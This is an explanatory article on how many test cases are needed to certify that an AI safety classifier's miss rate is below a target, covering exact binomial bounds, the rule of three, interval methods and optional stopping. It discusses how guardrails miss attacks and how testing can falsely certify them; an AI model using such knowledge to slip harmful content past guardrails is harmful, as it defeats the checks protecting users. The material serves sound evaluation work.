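# How many test cases it takes to certify a safety classifier's miss rate

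## What a claim about a miss rate says

A safety classifier, which engineers also call a guardrail, is a program that inspects the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks the ones that look harmful. Companies that run these classifiers often want to state how little harmful material gets past them, for instance "less than 1 percent". Nobody can try out every harmful request a classifier will ever meet, so the figure has to come from a test in which someone runs a collection of harmful items through the classifier and counts how many it lets through. The number of items needed depends on exactly what the tester wants to claim and on why the tester stopped.

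### Two errors and a threshold

Most classifiers give each item a score, typically between 0 and 1, and block every item whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that many deployed detectors expose only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level, so their users have no threshold to adjust. Either way, the item is blocked or allowed, and the classifier can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that it allows. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it blocks.

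According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, misses expose users to unsafe content, while false alarms make a product tiresome to use. Jawad and colleagues see an even greater difference in harm when the harmful items are attacks, because one missed request can compromise the whole system behind the guardrail. They therefore set a hard limit on misses and look for the classifier within that limit that lets through the largest share of harmless traffic, instead of maximising average accuracy.

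Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two thresholds for its classifiers, which it evaluates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from a dataset of toxic text. One threshold gives the best overall balance between the two errors. The other is the lowest score that any known harmful record received, so the classifier flags all of them. Even a worthless classifier would have zero misses on those records if its threshold were set this way, so the result doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the next harmful record.

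A classifier set to its lowest threshold blocks everything and misses nothing. Anthropic deliberately came fairly close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85 percent. Anthropic gave no miss rate for either version, but a miss rate alone would not have been enough to choose between them, because the launch version may well have had the lower rate even though biologists could hardly use it.

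Developers can also fix the false-alarm rate first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how well different designs withstood attack. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of Anthropic's real traffic. A refusal rate on ordinary traffic only approximates a false-alarm rate, since some of that traffic is harmful. The pair of rates at a fixed threshold is usually called the operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines it as the false-positive rate together with the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. One can analyze the miss rate separately, as long as somebody has checked that the false-alarm rate at the same threshold is tolerable.

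### What a complete claim names

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete claim for hypothetical software that must recognise stop signs. The population is images with a stop sign taken on public streets in Germany, and each image is one test case. The target is a failure probability of 0.002, and the confidence level is 0.9999. On a test set of 100,000 images, the software passes if it misses fewer than 149. The pass mark is well below 200 because software with a failure rate of exactly 0.002 would miss 200 images on average, so with a pass mark of 200 it would pass about half the time by luck.

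A miss rate is meaningful only for a stated population of harmful items. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) includes a run of Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used safety classifier, on two sets of such items. The classifier missed 15 percent of a curated set of violations and 46 percent of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, with false-alarm rates of 9 and 10 percent. Attackers make the population harder to specify because they choose what to send.

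A miss rate also depends on what counts as one test case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's published description of its model Claude 2. The example concerns a model's responses, but the same counting problem applies to a classifier. The model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive. The unit is larger when the attackers are human. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert, each adapted to the previous reply, as a single trial.

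The target and the confidence level are both percentages, and people mix them up. The target is the highest percentage of harmful items the classifier may let through. The confidence level limits how often the test procedure may pass a classifier whose miss rate is above the target.

The meaning of a miss rate claim also depends on the rule for ending the test. Suppose a tester reports 300 cases without a miss. They may have settled on 300 beforehand, or they may have discarded the results and started again after every miss, in which case almost any classifier would eventually produce such a run. The report would read the same either way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks one particular technique for getting round the safeguards "in over 99% of cases". The post identifies a narrow population but gives no number of cases, confidence level or stopping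 rule.

"No misses in 300 cases" records what happened to 300 items, while "miss rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence" is an inference about items that nobody tested. The inference requires that the tester drew the items independently and at random from the named population, labelled them correctly, left the classifier unchanged during the test and fixed the number 300 in advance. Under those conditions, 300 cases without a miss are just enough to support the claim, and the minimum is 299. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would have no misses in 300 cases 4.9 percent of the time. Testing only 200 cases would not be enough, because the same classifier would have no misses about 13 percent of the time.

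### The running example and its symbols

The running example is a developer who wants to show that a classifier's miss rate is below 1 percent and accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly certifying it. Let p be the unknown true miss rate in the stated population, and p* the target, here 0.01. The classifier misses k of the n test cases. False certification means passing a classifier whose p is at or above p*, and α is the allowed chance of it, here 0.05. The confidence level is 1 − α, or 95 percent.

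The 5 percent is a maximum, and only a classifier whose true miss rate is barely too high has close to that chance of passing. With 300 cases and no misses allowed, a classifier with a true miss rate of 2 percent would pass about once in 430 attempts.

Readers of the research papers should check what α means in each. Jawad and colleagues use α for the target and δ for the chance of error. *Available Guardrails* (2026), on certifying systems that answer only when they are confident enough, also uses α for the target, but γ for the chance of error. A reader who takes α to be the chance of error will confuse a classifier that may miss one attack in twenty with a test that may be wrong one time in twenty.

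### What the upper confidence bound means

Reports of test results often fail to distinguish the observed miss rate, the true miss rate and the upper confidence bound. In its evaluation, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system, missed 6 of 369 violations, so its observed rate k/n is 1.63 percent. Its true rate p, which remains unknown, is the share it would miss in the whole population from which those violations came. The upper confidence bound, at α of 5 percent, is about 3.2 percent. *Available Guardrails* describes this bound as the largest error rate consistent with the errors seen. Here, "consistent" means that if p were 3.2 percent, a test of 369 cases would produce six misses or fewer 5 percent of the time. A classifier is certified when the bound is no higher than the target miss rate.

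An observed miss rate doesn't show how many items were tested. A classifier that blocks 199 of 200 items and one that blocks 9,950 of 10,000 both have an observed miss rate of 0.5 percent, and both block "over 99%". Their upper bounds are 2.35 percent and 0.63 percent, so only the larger test meets the 1 percent target. "No harmful outputs observed" also leaves out the number of tests. Kaur computes that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57 percent, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14 percent.

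To understand the 95 percent attached to the bound, suppose a thousand teams test the same classifier, each on 300 fresh cases. The classifier's true miss rate is exactly 1 percent, but the teams do not know this. By chance, they see different numbers of misses and so calculate different bounds.

| Misses (k) | Teams out of 1,000, on average | Observed rate | Upper bound | Certified below 1 percent? |
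|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0% | 0.99% | yes |
| 1 | 149 | 0.33% | 1.57% | no |
| 2 | 224 | 0.67% | 2.08% | no |
| 3 | 225 | 1.00% | 2.56% | no |
| 4 or more | 353 | 1.33% or more | 3.0% or more | no |

The true rate is the same for every team, but the observed rate and the bound vary. Only the 49 teams without a miss compute a bound below the true rate. A 95 percent upper confidence bound comes from a method whose bound falls below the true rate in at most 5 percent of repeated tests, whatever the true rate is.

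The 95 percent in a certificate describes the reliability of the testing method, not the probability that this classifier is safe. In the table, 49 teams hold a certificate, and all 49 certificates are false because the classifier's miss rate is not below 1 percent, even though the method met its guarantee.

Neyman (1937) insisted that an unknown constant is not a random quantity in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, the paper that set out the theory of confidence intervals. Neyman did not know the thousandth decimal of π, but its value was fixed. A classifier's miss rate in a stated population is also a constant, so once a team has computed its bound, the true rate either lies below that bound or does not.

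Calculating the probability that a certified classifier is good requires a further assumption, called a prior, about which values were plausible before the test, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The prior can greatly change the result. Suppose a company's good candidate classifiers miss 0.1 percent of cases, its bad ones miss 1 percent, and each must get through 300 cases without a miss to pass. A good one passes 74 percent of the time and a bad one 4.9 percent. If half the candidates are good, 94 percent of those that pass are good. That share falls to 63 percent if one in ten candidates is good, and to 13 percent if one in a hundred is, in which case most certified classifiers are bad ones that got lucky. The confidence level is 95 percent in all three examples. It limits the share of bad classifiers that pass, but the share of passing classifiers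 that are bad also depends on how many candidates were bad to begin with.

A review of empirical studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading in every group studied, including people with long experience. Kläs and colleagues write that the failure rate lies below their bound "with probability CL", where CL is the confidence level. That wording is misleading unless the reader takes the probability to describe the method.

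### Bounding one classifier and comparing two

A developer may want to show that a new classifier has a lower miss rate than the old one. This is a separate claim, and supporting it usually takes more test cases. Suppose the new classifier misses none of 300 cases and the old one misses one. The bounds are 0.99 and 1.57 percent, so only the new one meets the target. But the results differ by only one case, and two equally good classifiers would often differ by that much.

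Kaur calculates, for harm rates in general, that bounding a rate below 1 percent with a 5 percent chance of false certification takes 299 prompts with no harmful outputs. Detecting that a rate has halved, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, takes about 3,679 prompts for each of the two systems, for an 80 percent chance of noticing. With that many prompts, the expected counts are roughly 37 and 18 harmful outputs, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. With 300 prompts each, the expected counts are only 3 and 1.5. A test using the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, would detect the halving less than a quarter of the time.

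Two classifiers' miss rates can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the contrary belief as a common error. The tester has to analyse the difference between the two rates directly. Running both classifiers on the same items helps, because then only the items on which they disagree are evidence of which is better.

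## Exact bounds from a fixed number of test cases

### A test that allows no misses

The minimum of 299 cases in the running example comes from the probability that a classifier catches every test case. A classifier with a true miss rate p catches a randomly drawn harmful item with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n independently drawn items with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who certifies only if the classifier misses nothing therefore certifies it with the same probability.

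That probability shrinks as p grows, so the tester only has to limit it for a classifier whose miss rate exactly equals the target p*. The requirement is (1 − p*)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p*) ≤ ln α. Dividing by ln(1 − p*), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p*)

With α = 0.05 and p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.99573 / 0.0100503, or 298.07, which the tester rounds up to 299. With 298 cases, a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would pass 5.004 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent limit.

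| Target miss rate | Cases without a miss, 95 percent confidence | Cases without a miss, 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer test cases than lowering the target miss rate. Cutting the allowed chance of false certification from 5 percent to 1 percent takes about 54 percent more cases, because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. For the 1 percent target, even 99.9 percent confidence takes just 688 cases. Cutting the target to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many cases, so very low targets soon require more harmful items than anyone can collect and label.

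The same result gives a higher bound at a higher confidence level. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) study a system that decides when a simple model can safely stand in for an expensive one. They calculate that no failures in 300 cases gives a bound of 0.76 percent at 90 percent confidence, 0.99 percent at 95 percent confidence, and 1.52 percent at 99 percent confidence.

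### The rule of three

To find the upper bound U after n cases without a miss, the tester solves (1 − U)^n = α, which gives U = 1 − α^(1/n). When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so nU is close to −ln α. For α = 0.05, −ln α is 2.996, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/n.

The statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this rule of three popular among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Doctors often face what *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) calls a zero-numerator problem, which is to estimate the probability of an event that could happen but hasn't yet appeared in the data. In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, none of 167 patients has a reaction, so the bound on the reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering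 and colleagues repeated the rule for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

The rule is close to the exact bound at 30 cases and very close at 300. In a published comment on the 2002 article, Browne proposed replacing it with 3/(n + 1.7), which is almost as easy to remember.

| Cases without a miss | Exact bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
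|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10.0% | 9.46% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.00% | 0.994% |

The rule of three contains two approximations, and both make the bound slightly too high. It therefore never certifies a classifier that would fail under the exact formula. It also requires few extra cases, with 300 instead of 299 for the 1 percent target and 3,000 instead of 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Browne's version stays within about 1 percent of the exact bound for three or more cases, and it also gives 299 for the 1 percent target. Below about 140 cases, however, it is usually slightly too low, so a tester whose result is near the pass mark should use the exact formula. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.31 for 90 percent confidence and 4.61 for 99 percent.

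### Allowing some misses

Requiring zero misses is strict, since even a very good classifier will eventually miss a case. A test with enough cases can allow a few misses and still keep the chance of false certification at 5 percent.

A classifier with miss rate p misses exactly i of n independent cases with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Adding these terms from i = 0 to i = k gives the probability of k misses or fewer. The sum shrinks as p grows, because a worse classifier is less likely to have so few misses. Clopper and Pearson (1934) took as their upper bound the value U at which the sum has fallen to α:

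C(n, 0)(1 − U)^n + C(n, 1) U(1 − U)^(n − 1) + … + C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n − k) = α

With k = 0, only the first term remains, so the equation becomes the zero-miss formula. For one miss in 300 cases, the solution is 1.57 percent. A classifier with that miss rate has a 0.9 percent chance of no misses and a 4.1 percent chance of exactly one, which add up to 5 percent.

The method gives a bound below a classifier's true miss rate, p, less than 5 percent of the time. This is because the bound is below p only if the number of misses is so small that a classifier with miss rate p would have that many or fewer less than 5 percent of the time. Let c be the largest such number. The bound is then too low exactly when the test produces c misses or fewer, which happens less than 5 percent of the time. If p is 1 percent and the test has 300 cases, c is zero, and the chance that the bound is too low is the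 4.9 percent in the running example.

U is also the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so it can be calculated without solving the equation by trial and error. To see why, suppose each test case gets a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as a miss if that number is below p. There are k misses or fewer exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p, and that number follows this beta distribution. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 299) returns the 1.57 percent bound for one miss in 300. Uddin and colleagues use this form of the bound, and so does *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting control programs whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect.

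Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Its upper limit is therefore a 97.5 percent bound. After 300 cases without a miss, that limit is 1.22 percent, while the one-sided 95 percent bound is 0.99 percent. A tester who uses the two-sided limit needs 368 cases without a miss to get below 1 percent, 69 more than a 95 percent bound requires. A tester who doesn't notice the difference may conclude that a sufficient test has failed.

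For the 1 percent target, the equation gives 299 cases with no misses allowed, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. The first allowed miss therefore adds 174 cases, the second 155 and the third 145. The rule of three can be extended to allow for misses, with a bound of about 3.0/n after no misses, 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

GS and colleagues give the corresponding numbers for a target failure rate of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. They need 45 simulated runs if no failures are allowed, 77 if one is allowed, 105 for two, 132 for three, 306 for ten and 2,275 for a hundred. The highest observed failure rate that still passes rises from 1.3 percent with one failure allowed to 4.4 percent with a hundred.

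In one test by GS and colleagues, a control program failed in 0.81 percent of 10,000 runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.04 percent. Even with that many runs, the bound was 0.23 percentage points above the observed rate. It met the paper's 5 percent target but would have missed a 1 percent target. The bound was this high partly because they tested each program under nine noise settings and divided the 10 percent chance of error among them. In a single test at 95 percent confidence, the same 81 failures would have given a bound of 0.97 percent.

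### The chance that a good classifier passes

All these plans limit the chance of false certification to 5 percent, but they differ in how often they pass a classifier that should pass (their power). A developer can calculate the power beforehand by putting the expected miss rate into the same binomial sum.

| Misses allowed | Cases | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% | If p = 0.2% | If p = 0.5% |
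|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 99.9% | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |

A classifier that misses one harmful item in a thousand has a tenth of the target miss rate, but it still fails the 299-case test about one time in four. Allowing one miss requires 174 more cases and lowers the chance of failing to about one in twelve. There is little reason to allow more than two misses for a classifier this good.

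A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent is well below the 1 percent target, but it fails the zero-miss test 78 percent of the time. Even with 773 cases, it has less than an even chance of passing. The smallest plan that passes it at least 80 percent of the time uses 1,941 cases and allows 12 misses. The number of cases needed for a 1 percent target therefore ranges from about 300 to about 2,000, depending on how good the developer believes the classifier is.

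For the zero-miss test, the chance of passing depends almost entirely on the ratio of the true miss rate to the target, p/p*. It is roughly 0.05 raised to the power of that ratio. A classifier with half the target miss rate therefore has about a 22 percent chance of passing (the square root of 0.05), whether the target is 1 percent with 299 cases or 0.01 percent with 29,956. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a classifier needs a miss rate of about 1/28 of the target, or 0.035 percent in the running example.

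Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is bad. One miss in 299 cases is an observed rate of 0.33 percent, and classifiers with true miss rates far below the 1 percent target will often miss one case in a test of this size. The tester can conclude only that this test did not show the miss rate to be below 1 percent.

The tester has to choose a row of the table before running the first case, because moving from 299 to 473 cases after seeing a miss raises the total chance of false certification above 5 percent.

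### Why the usual margin of error fails

Most introductory courses teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution and named after the statistician Abraham Wald. It takes the observed rate k/n and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error:

k/n ± z × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

The value of z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95 percent interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. If there are no misses, k/n and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the test had ten cases or ten thousand. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent has a 90 percent chance of producing no misses in ten cases, so a tester who trusted the formula would usually certify it. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency physicians, warned that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur.

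With one miss in 300 cases, the Wald interval is more plausible but still wrong. Its upper limit is 0.99 percent, while the exact two-sided limit is 1.84 percent. Its lower limit is −0.32 percent, which is impossible for a miss rate. A tester who used the Wald interval would certify a classifier after zero or one miss in 300 cases. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent would then pass 19.8 percent of the time, about four times the allowed chance.

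A larger test doesn't reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the nominal 95 percent Wald interval, which is how often it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5 percent, coverage rises slowly with the number of cases to 94.5 percent at 591, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592.

A single extra case can do this because the number of misses has to be a whole number. The interval after exactly one miss extends up to 0.5006 percent with 591 cases, which just includes the true rate, but only to 0.4997 percent with 592, which just excludes it. Exactly one miss happens 15.3 percent of the time, so coverage immediately drops by about 15 percentage points. It recovers as the test grows, until the interval after two misses also falls below the true rate. Brown and colleagues found the next drop at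 954 cases, where coverage goes from 94.8 to 85.2 percent.

Textbooks usually advise using the Wald interval only when the expected number of misses, np, is at least 5 or 10. Nobody can check this condition without knowing p, and it isn't strict enough. Brown and colleagues showed that, however large the test, some true miss rates with np of at least 5 give coverage of about 87.5 percent or less. With np of at least 10, the figure is 92.6 percent. GS and colleagues cite these results in rejecting the Wald interval for safety certificates.

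### Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull

Brown and colleagues recommended three replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate miss rate p, as √[p(1 − p)/n]. It includes every p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate. After no misses, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²) rather than zero.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a beta prior with both parameters equal to ½, which is meant to express little knowledge of p. After the test, its upper bound is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. Brown and colleagues point out that this equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for half a miss fewer than the test produced. The difference is modest when there are several misses, but when there are none, the calculation amounts to putting minus half a miss into the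 Clopper–Pearson formula.

The Agresti–Coull interval is the simplest of the three. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, it adds about two misses and two catches to the results and then applies the Wald formula.

The following figures use each method as a one-sided 95 percent bound. The last column gives the chance that a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent passes a test that allows no misses and has the size shown in the previous column.

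| Method | Bound after 0 misses in 300 | Bound after 1 miss in 300 | Clean cases needed for 1 percent | Actual chance of false certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.99% | 1.57% | 299 | 4.95% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.48% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 1.30% | 191 | 14.7% |
| Agresti–Coull | 1.08% | 1.61% | 324 | 3.9% |
| Wald | 0% | 0.88% | 1 | 99% |

With exactly 300 cases, Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys all lead to certification after no misses and refusal after one. They differ when a developer uses them to choose the number of cases. A developer who relied on the Jeffreys bound could plan a test of only 191 cases, and the chance of false certification would be nearly three times the stated 5 percent.

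Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys upper limit is too small after zero events, and proposed a modified interval that uses the exact Clopper–Pearson upper limit in that case. Here, zero events means a run with no misses, which is the case that matters most to safety testers.

Brown and colleagues were also judging two-sided intervals, whereas certification uses only the upper end. An interval can have good two-sided coverage because it extends too far at one end and not far enough at the other. In their reply to comments on the article, they acknowledged that the intervals they studied make one-sided errors that cancel, and they named Wilson among those that lack one-sided accuracy. A recommendation that works well for estimating an ordinary proportion therefore does not carry over to a claim that a miss rate is below 1 percent.

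### Are exact bounds too cautious?

Brown and colleagues called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Its coverage is never below 95 percent but can be well above it, which makes the interval wider. They argued that a 95 percent interval should cover the truth about 95 percent of the time. They thought a guarantee of at least 95 percent implies a precision that the rest of the analysis seldom has, because most statistical models are only approximately right.

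Several statisticians disagreed in comments printed with the article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta said that if exact coverage is unattainable, people would ordinarily prefer too much coverage to too little. They compared the recommended intervals with those from two methods that guarantee 95 percent coverage and are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson, and found the difference in length mostly negligible. Brown and colleagues replied that the guaranteed intervals could be 8 or 10 percent longer on average, which they did not consider negligible.

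A developer who plans the number of test cases can avoid nearly all the waste in the exact bound, which strengthens the case for using it to certify a classifier. The waste arises because misses come in whole numbers, so the actual chance of false certification can fall well below the 5 percent allowed. For example, a tester with 472 cases cannot allow any misses, since allowing one requires 473 cases, and the chance of false certification is then only 0.9 percent. The chance is 4.95 percent with 299 cases and no misses allowed, and 4.98 percent with 473 cases and one miss allowed.

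Clopper–Pearson gives the lowest one-sided upper bound of any method whose bound is too low at most 5 percent of the time and never falls as misses increase. The shorter two-sided intervals save length by dividing the allowed error differently between their two ends, but a one-sided bound has only one end. Suppose a method gave a bound of 1.4 percent after one miss in 300, instead of Clopper–Pearson's 1.57 percent, and no higher bound after zero misses. For a classifier with a true miss rate of 1.5 percent, this bound would be too low whenever the test produced zero misses or one, which happens 6.0 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent allowed. The same argument works for any number of misses.

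A developer who wants to test fewer cases can accept a higher chance of error and report it. The 268 clean cases that satisfy the Wilson bound support an exact claim at 93.2 percent confidence. Brown and colleagues are right that the assumptions behind any of these figures hold only approximately, and near-duplicate test cases or wrong labels can matter far more than the gap between 268 and 299. But a method that adds its own error to these problems makes the final claim harder to interpret.

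Upper bounds mislead when people treat them as estimates and use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when someone combines several probabilities. Suppose a company tests its classifier on ten kinds of harmful request, each making up a tenth of the population, with 300 cases of each and no misses. The bound for each kind is 0.99 percent, so the average of the bounds is also 0.99 percent. But the 3,000 cases together give a bound of 0.10 percent for the whole population. Averaging the bounds assumes that all ten miss rates are at their upper limits at once, and if they were, the chance of seeing no misses would be about one in ten trillion. The company should instead calculate a single bound for the whole population from all 3,000 cases.

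*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". It recommends putting all available information into a prior and then reporting the full range of uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. It also warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. In the running example, a prior that treats every miss rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely requires 298 clean cases, while the Jeffreys prior requires 191.

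An informative prior makes sense when a developer is choosing a classifier and has good records of how earlier ones performed. It is harder to defend in a certificate meant for outsiders, because the party that wants the classifier to pass would usually supply the prior. If that prior put 95 percent of its weight below a miss rate of 1 percent, the classifier would qualify for certification without any test cases.

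## Stopping when the results look good

The exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases before seeing any results. Developers would rather not collect 628 harmful items at the outset if 299 might be enough. But a developer who finds one miss in 299 cases will be tempted to run a few more, and the classifier may well be good, since even very good ones often fail the zero-miss test. Using the results so far to decide when to stop testing, which statisticians call optional stopping, raises the chance of false certification even if the tester calculates every bound correctly.

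### Three looks at one growing test

Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is exactly 1 percent, so it would be wrong to certify that the rate is below 1 percent. A tester runs 299 cases and certifies the classifier if it misses none. Otherwise the tester adds 174 cases, for a total of 473, and certifies it if it has missed only one. If it has missed more, the tester adds another 155, for a total of 628, and certifies it if it has missed only two. Each of these plans, used alone, keeps the chance of false certification below 5 percent.

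The classifier passes the first look with probability 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent.

The classifier reaches the second look only if it missed at least one of the first 299 cases, because testing ends there if it missed none. To pass, it can have only one miss in total, so it must miss exactly one of the first 299 cases and none of the next 174. The miss can fall on any of the 299 cases, so the probability is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472, or 2.60 percent.

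The classifier passes at the third look only if it misses exactly two of the first 473 cases, at least one of them in the first 299, and none of the last 155. There are 44,551 ways to place both misses in the first 299 cases and 299 × 174 = 52,026 ways to place one there and one in the next 174. The probability is 96,577 × 0.01² × 0.99^626, or 1.79 percent. The table extends the calculation for a tester who continues past the third look.

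| Total cases | Misses allowed | Chance of first passing here | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 4.95% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 2.60% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 1.79% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 1.38% | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 1.11% | 11.8% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 0.94% | 12.8% |

Recalculating the bound after every case would give the same totals. For example, a classifier with one miss in 500 cases had at most one miss in the first 473, so it had already passed by then.

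Stopping early can save test cases. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent passes one of the first three looks 98 percent of the time and needs about 355 cases on average. It passes a fixed test of 628 cases 97 percent of the time. Sequential tests set a stricter pass mark at each look and still keep much of this saving.

### Why unlimited looks approach certainty

Each further look adds less to the chance of wrongly certifying the classifier than the one before, because it mostly reuses old cases, but that chance still approaches 100 percent as the looks continue. If each look included a hundred times as many cases as the last, 99 percent of the cases would be new each time, so the classifier would get a nearly fresh test with about a 5 percent chance of passing. With enough of these tests it would eventually pass, and a tester who also looked in between could only certify it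 sooner.

That argument applies to a classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the target. If the true rate is higher, the observed rate eventually settles above the target, and further looks stop improving the chance of passing. For a classifier that misses 2 percent, three looks raise that chance from 0.24 to 0.29 percent, and unlimited looks raise it only to about 0.30 percent. For one that misses 1.1 percent, three looks raise it from 3.7 to 6.6 percent. Optional stopping therefore mainly lets through classifiers that are slightly worse than the target, but it still breaks the certificate's 5 percent limit.

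In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe measured how repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their results for normally distributed data with no real effect, tested at the 5 percent level at equally spaced looks. The chance of a false positive is 14.2 percent after 5 looks, 37.4 percent after 100 and 53.0 percent after 1,000. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks and found 37.6 percent.

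The false positive rate rises more slowly for yes-or-no data. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces the 1969 figures, which are 10.7 percent after 20 observations, 17.1 percent after 50 and 22.7 percent after 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated testing whether a fair coin was fair after every toss, and got 22.7 percent by 100 tosses and 26 percent by 150. The figures are lower partly because a count of heads can only change by whole numbers. Even five heads in a row isn't significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so the first five tests can't produce a false positive. The classifier in the running example can't pass before case 299 for the same reason.

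McPherson later explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note. It showed that checking the results ten times, without correcting for the repeated checks, raises a 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025). Few people acted on the note at the time, partly because trials in the 1970s ran on paper forms and seldom had interim data to check. An automated classifier test, by contrast, produces interim results after every case.

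Checking results constantly and stopping when they look good can produce a false finding more often than not. In *AV-AIVAT*, a study of AI agents that play poker, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) took the results of 71,439 hands and shifted them so that the average gain was zero. In each of 2,000 simulated runs, they drew up to 5,000 hands, checked an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every hand from the 30th, and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. They found a nonexistent effect in 1,227 runs (61 percent), and half of these findings came within 59 hands. When they added a small real advantage of 0.05 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet), the share of runs that found an effect rose only to 87 percent, so a claim made this way hardly distinguishes a small effect from none.

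The 61 percent figure doesn't apply to a safety classifier, because those runs could err in either direction and allowed nearly 5,000 looks. Poker winnings are also very uneven, which probably made the ordinary interval too narrow after 30 hands even without repeated looks.

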